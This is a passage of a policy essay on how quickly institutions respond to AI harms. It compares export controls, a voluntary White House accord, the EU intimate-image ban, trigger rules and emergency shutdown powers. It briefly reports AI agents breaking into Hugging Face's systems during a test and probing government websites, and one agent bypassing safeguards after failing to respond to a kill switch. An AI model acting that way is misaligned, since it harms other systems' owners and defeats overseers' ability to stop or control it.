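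On September 29, 75 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies joined voluntarily and face no legal penalty for breaking it. Trump issued an executive order the same day, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

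The breach was one of several reasons for the accord. OpenAI's agents had since probed government websites, and the head of Anthropic had publicly called for slower development. By September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll AP cites.

The companies had few deadlines until officials met them on December 3 to set some. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. If the companies meet these deadlines, the standards will be in place 199 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, about as long as China's rules on AI companions took from draft to effect. The two periods don't start at the same stage, but the comparison shows that a voluntary agreement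 isn't necessarily much quicker than a rule.

The comparison with June suggests that governments do not always respond according to the seriousness of a harm. The jailbreak led to a binding order within a day, though it had hurt nobody that the public knew of, while the breach harmed another company's systems and led only to a promise after two and a half months. The most likely reason is that the government had no equivalent tool for the breach. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, so there was no product for the Commerce Department to keep from foreign customers. Politics may also have played a part. Herrera and Nolan describe a long feud between the administration and Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons.

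### The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images

Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok began asking it to undress people in ordinary photographs, and the results spread across X. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. European legislators were negotiating the Digital Omnibus at the time and added a ban on AI systems that make such images. The ban became law on July 27, about seven months after the images spread, and has applied since December 2.

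Eleven months is quick for the EU, and victims in 2026 benefited from a bill that legislators had to finish by August. Victims of the first deepfake videos, in late 2017, waited about nine years for the EU's response, slightly longer than the American removal system took.

The ban is much stronger than the White House accord. Companies that break the AI Act's prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher, and the ban has no end date. It will work best against large services such as Grok, because regulators can identify and fine them more easily than people who run freely available models on their own computers. The ban has applied only since the beginning of December, so it is too early to know how well national authorities will enforce it.

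### Speed, quality and durability

The starting dates in the table are the events that set off each response, not the first signs of the underlying harm.

| Action | Counted from | Days to action | Legal force | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jassy's warning, June 11 | 1 | Binding, on disputed authority | 18 days |
| White House accord | Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | 75 | None | Since September 29, with the first deadlines on December 31 |
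| EU ban on intimate images | Spread of the Grok images, about January 1 | About 335 | Binding, with large fines | Since December 2, with no end date |

The fastest of these measures lasted the shortest time, and the slowest will probably last the longest. Three cases can't establish a rule, but there is good reason to expect this pattern. One official can issue an order in an afternoon and withdraw it just as easily, whereas a law that must pass two chambers is as slow to repeal as it is to adopt.

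A measure should last as long as the danger it addresses. The CARES Act's payments were supposed to be temporary, and it would have been a mistake to leave Anthropic's models offline once officials were satisfied with the new filter. A lasting law can also keep a bad guess in force. But the June order ended without a general rule, although other companies' models had similar weaknesses and new models were only weeks away. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that the settlement left open who is responsible for controlling access to such models and how much imperfection the government will accept. The next jailbreak could therefore restart the same argument.

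A quick decision can still have useful effects. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the government has tools to limit their models if they don't cooperate. Developers may therefore take the voluntary testing program more seriously, even if the June order was poorly targeted.

### What predicts a quick response

The cases differ in whether there was a clear event, whether people could identify the cause, and whether officials had a remedy they could use at once.

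| Harm | Clear event | Identifiable cause | Ready remedy | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery deaths, 1924 | Yes | Yes | Yes, stopping sales | Local bans within weeks |
| Lead in city air | No | Disputed for decades | Not until the 1970s | A national law after 45 years |
| Chinese import competition | No | Disputed for about a decade | Yes, but presidents seldom used it | A small aid program |
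| Pandemic layoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes, existing payment systems | A law within weeks |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes, export licenses | An order in one day |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Yes | No | A voluntary accord after 75 days |
| AI-generated intimate images, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, a bill already under way | A ban after 11 months |

Where all three features were present, a response came within a year, and usually much sooner. The breach suggests that a government without a ready remedy may still act quickly, but weakly. These cases are too few, and too easy to classify in hindsight, to be a proper test. The president's refusal to use the tariffs on Chinese goods shows that a remedy does little good if the person who controls it thinks using it would do more damage than the original harm.

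A separate event can draw attention to a harm. From 1999 to 2015, British courts convicted hundreds of people who ran local post offices, largely because a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. *Computer Weekly* reported their complaints in 2009, and a High Court judge found serious defects in the system in 2019. Most of the convictions still stood in January 2024, when a television drama about the victims aired. Less than five months later, with little new evidence but more public concern, Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions.

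It is difficult to rely on faster harm to bring a faster response, because AI can speed up a harm without necessarily giving it a clear event or an obvious cause. A company that fired 10,000 people and credited AI would provide both. If thousands of companies each stopped hiring a few graduates, the change could be just as fast and much larger, but there would be no single event to report. The cause could also be disputed, as economists already disagree over whether AI explains the decline in young workers' employment. The loss might become visible only when unemployment rose sharply. Congress could then send people money quickly, as it did in 2020, but it has no equally ready way to restore the entry-level jobs in which those graduates would have learned their trade.

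## Ways to speed up institutions or slow the change

In 2020, Congress could send money to laid-off workers within weeks because the payment systems already existed. Many proposals for governing AI would likewise shorten the response time, *R*, by preparing a response before a harm arrives. Others would slow the change itself to lengthen *H*, the time until a harm becomes irreversible.

The table sorts the main ways of shortening *R* by stage.

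| Stage | Proposal | How it saves time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Incident reports, better surveys | Officials hear of a problem sooner | The law describes the wrong incidents |
| Agenda-setting | A special committee on AI | One body takes charge of the subject | Existing committees resist |
| Enactment | Trigger rules, delegated updating | Legislators vote before the harm arrives | The trigger measures the wrong thing |
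| Implementation | Deadlines with default rules, AI tools | Delay costs someone who can prevent it | The agency issues a poor rule on time |
| Enforcement | Emergency orders, outside auditors | Officials can act before a trial | Officials misuse the power |

None of the American bills discussed here had become law by early December 2026, and some existed only as outlines.

### Earlier warning

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

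The Beyer-Jacobs bill, formally the SAFE AI Act, would also require incident reports. Its three sponsors published an outline on November 19 and were still taking advice on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Incident reports do little to detect slow-onset harms, because a company that stops hiring graduates has no incident to report. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would help more. It would have the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics add questions about AI to their surveys, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing center.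 *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts the center's current budget at about $10 million, compared with the Food and Drug Administration's $2.1 billion for overseeing drugs. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The new House caucus on AI avoids this dispute because it has no power over bills. Lau and colleagues report that it plans to act as a rapid-response group, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what caused an incident. That could save some weeks of confusion, though a caucus can't compel anyone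 to testify.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

A trigger rule is a law that legislators pass in advance and that takes effect when a measurement reaches a set threshold. It can shorten the response by years. In the earlier example of a harmful product that spread from 10 to 90 percent of firms in four years, a response that took seven years came after nearly every firm had adopted the product. A trigger rule set at 10 percent, with one year's notice to firms, would have taken effect when 25 percent had adopted the product.

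Since 1970, American unemployment insurance has extended benefits without a vote in Congress when unemployment in a state is high enough. Workers who have used up their regular benefits can then get more, usually for 13 weeks. Under the basic test, at least 5 percent of insured workers must be drawing benefits, and that rate must be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

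The test works less well than it used to. A smaller share of the unemployed now draw benefits than in the 1970s, so the rate seldom reaches 5 percent. Few states passed the test in the 2001 recession, and Congress had to create a temporary program instead. The comparison with earlier years also fails in a long slump, because unemployment that stays high eventually stops counting as a rise. Congress had to adjust that part of the test in 2010.

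The triggers in the AI bills mostly determine which companies the law covers. Under the Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast, training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the most capable model on the market could fall outside the law for its first year or longer, unless regulators count it as a new version of an older system.

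Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents that occur in structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

A trigger also needs a reliable measurement. In a June critique of a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the framework's most important requirements depended on methods that nobody had developed, including measures for loss of control and recursive self-improvement. A legal limit on either has no effect until someone can tell whether a model has crossed it.

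Job losses can be measured, but their cause is in doubt. Suppose Congress had passed a program that started when employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell 10 percent behind that of their peers. The 19 percent gap in the Stanford payroll data would already have triggered it, whether or not AI was responsible. If AI was not responsible, taxing it would be a serious mistake, but helping young people find work would be a minor one, since they need help in either case. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers that keep their workers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a fund would suit an automatic trigger because it would do little damage if AI turned out not to be the cause.

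### Updating thresholds without a new law

If better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train could be matched two years later with about 10<sup>25</sup>. A threshold fixed at 10<sup>26</sup> would miss the newer model.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk, and imposes extra duties on its developer, if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can change that figure or add other indicators through a delegated act, a binding rule that it writes under powers granted by the legislators. The change becomes law unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate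 a single model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. This lets it cover models that gain their ability from inference instead of training.

Critics of broad delegation object that it weakens accountability. Voters can't remove the officials who write delegated acts, and changing one number can impose large costs on a company that Parliament never meant to cover. The EU responds by limiting the delegated power. Its treaties reserve the essential parts of a law for Parliament and the Council, and either can take the power back at any time. The power lasts five years but renews automatically unless one of them objects. These limits work only if legislators pay attention, since the Commission can treat their silence as consent.

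Congress can't copy the arrangement exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision on its own. To block an agency's rule, both chambers have to pass a resolution, and then either the president has to sign it or two thirds of each chamber have to override a veto.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took the stricter approach of requiring Congress to approve changes beforehand. Their 2025 bill would make developers submit models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations for government testing. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress would keep full control, but changing the threshold would take about as long as amending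 any other statute.

Other proposals leave the technical questions to experts. Senator Maria Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Mark Kelly would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Kornbluh compares this to the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle viruses. Under such a system, Congress would decide that more dangerous models need stronger protection, and specialists could move a model between levels as evidence came in. The sponsors of the Beyer-Jacobs bill call it "built to adapt as the technology changes", but they don't explain in their announcement who would adapt it.

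### Deadlines and default rules

Kelly's framework would give the agencies six months to publish their standards, according to Kornbluh. The Kill Switch Act would require rules 90 days after enactment. Both deadlines are shorter than the 240 days that White House reviews and public comment alone can take. Unless Congress waived some of those steps, the agencies would probably be late.

An agency that misses a deadline usually faces only a lawsuit, and a judge then sets a new date. A 1985 study found that the Environmental Protection Agency had met about 14 percent of its statutory deadlines.

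Congress took a stronger approach in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. The EPA had been slow to restrict the burial of hazardous waste, and many legislators distrusted its leadership. The amendments set deadlines for the agency to decide how companies had to treat each group of wastes before burying it. If the EPA missed a deadline, a restriction already written into the statute would apply automatically, a type of default rule that lawyers call a hammer.

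| Deadline | Wastes | Default if the EPA set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| November 1986 | Solvents and dioxins | A ban on land disposal |
| July 1987 | Liquids containing cyanides, certain metals or strong acids, among others | A ban |
| August 1988 | The first third of the remaining listed wastes | Landfill only under strict conditions |
| June 1989 | The second third | The same conditions |
| May 1990 | All the rest | A ban |

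The EPA issued a major rule by each of the five dates. In 1988 and 1989 it let the milder default apply to some wastes, and it postponed several bans because there were too few treatment plants. A court later struck down part of the 1990 rule. Even so, the agency dealt with hundreds of wastes in five and a half years, less time than OSHA has taken on average to finish a single significant standard.

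Companies that produced hazardous waste would normally have welcomed a late rule. The hammer gave them a reason to help the agency finish on time, because a missed deadline would trigger a ban they feared.

Who gains from delay under an AI law would also depend on what happens by default when the government misses a deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a powerful model before release. If the government doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would protect companies from an endless review, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through.

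A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Developers would then want the new regulator to be well funded and quick, but anyone who wanted to stop AI development permanently could do so by blocking the regulator's funding.

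Automatic consequences for missing a deadline also have to be credible. Companies have little reason to hurry if they expect legislators to postpone the deadline, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems.

Dickinson objects to legislating at the speed of technology, warning that premature rules can lock in early designs. Six months is very little time for agencies to learn how to measure loss of control. But a default rule doesn't have to be good enough to keep. In 1984 Congress wrote defaults that hardly anyone wanted to live under, and the EPA replaced nearly all of them with more careful rules.

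### Sunset clauses

One of Dickinson's case studies is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which made it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Courts disagreed for years over whether that included an employee who misused a database he was allowed to open. The Supreme Court didn't settle the question until 2021, when it ruled that it did not.

A sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, would have forced Congress to return to the question sooner. Sunset clauses are the usual answer to the fear that hasty rules will preserve mistakes, but their record is mixed. Congress put an expiry date on sixteen of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two let the government obtain business records. In 2013 the public learned that the National Security Agency had used it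 to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The review was effective that time because the public had learned about the collection before the power was due to expire.

Useful laws can also expire by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed during the government shutdown of October 2025, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it temporarily. The Great American AI Act would renew it, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

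The same draft would override state laws on AI models for three years. If Congress had no good federal system by then, the states could act again, which would give technology companies that want a single national standard a reason to help make the federal system work. Three years is still a long time to keep the states out, since they have so far passed AI laws much faster than Congress. The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new state obligations on audits and incident reports, but Trahan proposed on November 19 to keep state laws that are more protective. The Beyer-Jacobs bill would also set only a minimum standard.

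### Emergency orders

In June 2026, the Commerce Department had to rely on an export law to take two Anthropic models offline, and it was doubtful that the law applied. Several proposals would give officials an explicit power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Grounds | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | The secretary must make a formal finding |
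| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident | It must consult Commerce and intelligence officials |
| California recommendations | State officials | An imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control | A court can suspend the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The judge decides before anything happens |

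California's plan stems from an executive order by Governor Newsom. It would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, lift it when the danger passes, and then investigate what went wrong, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature must approve the plan before it takes effect.

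Anthropic's draft protects developers best against a hostile official. A judge can grant a temporary order within a day or so if the evidence is clear, but it may well not be. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable disaster from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. Every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had disclosed came near the damage threshold. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have justified an order under this draft.

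These powers fit sudden harms, but no official could use them against a gradual loss of jobs or of human control over institutions, because neither produces an imminent catastrophe. The November proposals focus far more on dangerous models than on slow-onset harm. That is understandable after a summer of breaches, but slow-onset harm is the part of the pacing problem that institutions have handled worst.

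### What AI can do for rule-makers

Governments have begun to use AI to speed up their own work. The British government's AI team built a tool called Consult, which reads the responses to a public consultation, proposes a list of themes and assigns each response to one or more of them. Its first live test, in 2025, covered more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers.

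The evaluators compared the tool's labels with those of human reviewers and reported an average F1 score of 0.76. This score combines the proportion of the tool's labels that the reviewers accepted with the proportion of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If the two were equal, about one in four of the tool's labels was wrong, and the tool missed about one in four of the reviewers' labels. That is good enough to show what most people are worried about, but the tool could easily miss the one response that points out a flaw nobody else noticed, which may be the most valuable.

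Later that year, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The government reported that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

AI can also write drafts. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations, and that officials hoped to send a rule to the White House for review within 30 days of the first idea. A rule drafted this quickly still has to hold up in court. If the agency's staff can't defend reasoning that a model supplied, the resulting delay may be several times longer than the time saved on drafting.

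AI can speed up drafting, sorting comments, searching old rules for conflicts and estimating costs. But people still need time to learn about a proposal and object to it, however fast an agency can read their objections. Legislators still have to bargain, and inspectors still have to visit sites. Suppose a rule takes four years, of which drafting and reading comments take one. If AI does that year's work ten times as fast, the rule still takes just over three years.

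The public has the same AI tools as agencies, and some people will misuse them. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality in 2017, it received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Language models make fake comments cheaper to produce and more varied, so agencies that save time on reading comments may spend some of it working out who wrote them.

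### Two models of slower adoption

If governments can't make institutions much faster, they could slow the change those institutions have to respond to. Two economic models describe when this would be worthwhile.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model of gradual adoption, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. Let *p* be the initial probability that a disaster is possible and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would then strike. After *t* years without one, the probability falls to

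*p*e<sup>−*λt*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*e<sup>−*λt*</sup>).

With illustrative values of 20 percent for *p* and 0.1 for *λ*, the probability falls to about 8 percent after ten quiet years and 3 percent after twenty. As it falls, adoption becomes worthwhile in one sector after another.

Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they receive the gains and bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use can correct this, but the right tax differs by sector. A uniform tax or delay helps in the model, though it holds back harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

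In *Optimal Gradualism* (2022), Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo model a new technology that is safe and makes society richer but displaces workers. These workers need time to move into other jobs and have little savings or insurance to live on until they do. Lehr and Restrepo find that, under these conditions, a temporary tax on the technology can leave society better off.

A small tax on automation mainly discourages machines that are barely cheaper than the workers they would replace, so the economy loses little. The loss grows roughly with the square of the tax, while the help to workers grows in proportion to it. Some tax is therefore worthwhile, but a very high one isn't. As workers move to other jobs, fewer need the protection, and the government should phase the tax out.

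Delaying automation can reduce layoffs because some workers leave or retire in the meantime. Suppose a machine can replace all one million workers in an occupation, 10 percent of those remaining leave or retire each year anyway, and nobody new joins. If the machine arrives now, a million people lose their jobs, compared with about 590,000 if it arrives in five years.

Lehr and Restrepo apply their formulas to Chinese import competition, the automation of routine jobs and Colombia's opening to trade in 1990. Their argument for a temporary tax is weaker where the government can compensate displaced workers directly, and it depends on the tax ending. An industry that benefits from the tax will lobby to keep it, and workers may stay in a declining occupation because of it. A tax on AI would also need a workable definition of using AI at work, whereas customs officers can count imported goods.

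The main objection to slowing down is that it postpones the benefits. If AI led to a drug that saved 10,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 10,000 more deaths, which are as irreversible as any lock-in. The two models only partly address this objection. They support slowing down where the danger or displacement is greatest, so a laboratory could still search for drugs with the AI models it already has. But a limit on building stronger AI models would delay whatever those models might have discovered. Whether that delay is justified depends on how likely a lasting disaster is, and informed people disagree enormously about this.

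### Calls to pace AI development

In 2026, leaders of AI companies began to ask for slower progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that progress should be slow enough for safety work to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with his call for a controlled slowdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that employees of AI companies have also warned that their newest models may be becoming too powerful to control and able to trick their human overseers.

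Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30. It includes risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, independent tests with government power to block an unsafe model, and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. This goes much further than the draft bill his company had circulated weeks earlier. Developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor.

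The waiting period would slow AI development proportionally more as AI sped up the research. If a company needs six months to build each generation, a wait of 60 to 90 days makes the cycle a third to a half longer. If AI cut the work to one month, the same wait would make the cycle three to four times as long. However fast the research became, a company could produce at most about four to six generations a year. The rule would be a small burden now and would constrain companies mainly if recursive self-improvement began in earnest, when governments would most need the time.

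The companies' own delays have been short. Anthropic says it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer. METR's time horizon doubles roughly every four months, so six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. Each company also decides for itself when to resume, and a rival that doesn't pause can catch up in the meantime.

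Amodei rejects a complete pause. He considers it infeasible, and he fears that authoritarian states would build the most powerful AI first and that people would lose the benefits. Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough and that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". His bill with Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently.

The ban would need to define clearly which systems it covers. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization, and keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Existing systems have arguably done each of these. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent bypassed several safeguards after failing to respond to a kill switch. Depending on how the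 bill combines the criteria, the ban could cover models already in use.

The campaign group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. But a pause would help only if institutions used the time. If it lasted until a new federal agency had finished its first major rule, it could easily run into the 2030s, and companies in other countries would not be required to wait.

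A speed limit is less drastic but harder to police. An inspector can check whether a company has released a model, but research use happens inside the company and varies in degree. Most of the gain at Anthropic so far has come from AI assisting people, so there may be no single day when a model starts to build its successor. Regulators would have to decide whether an engineer who asks a new model to fix a training program has violated the waiting period, and they would need evaluators inside the company to detect such requests.
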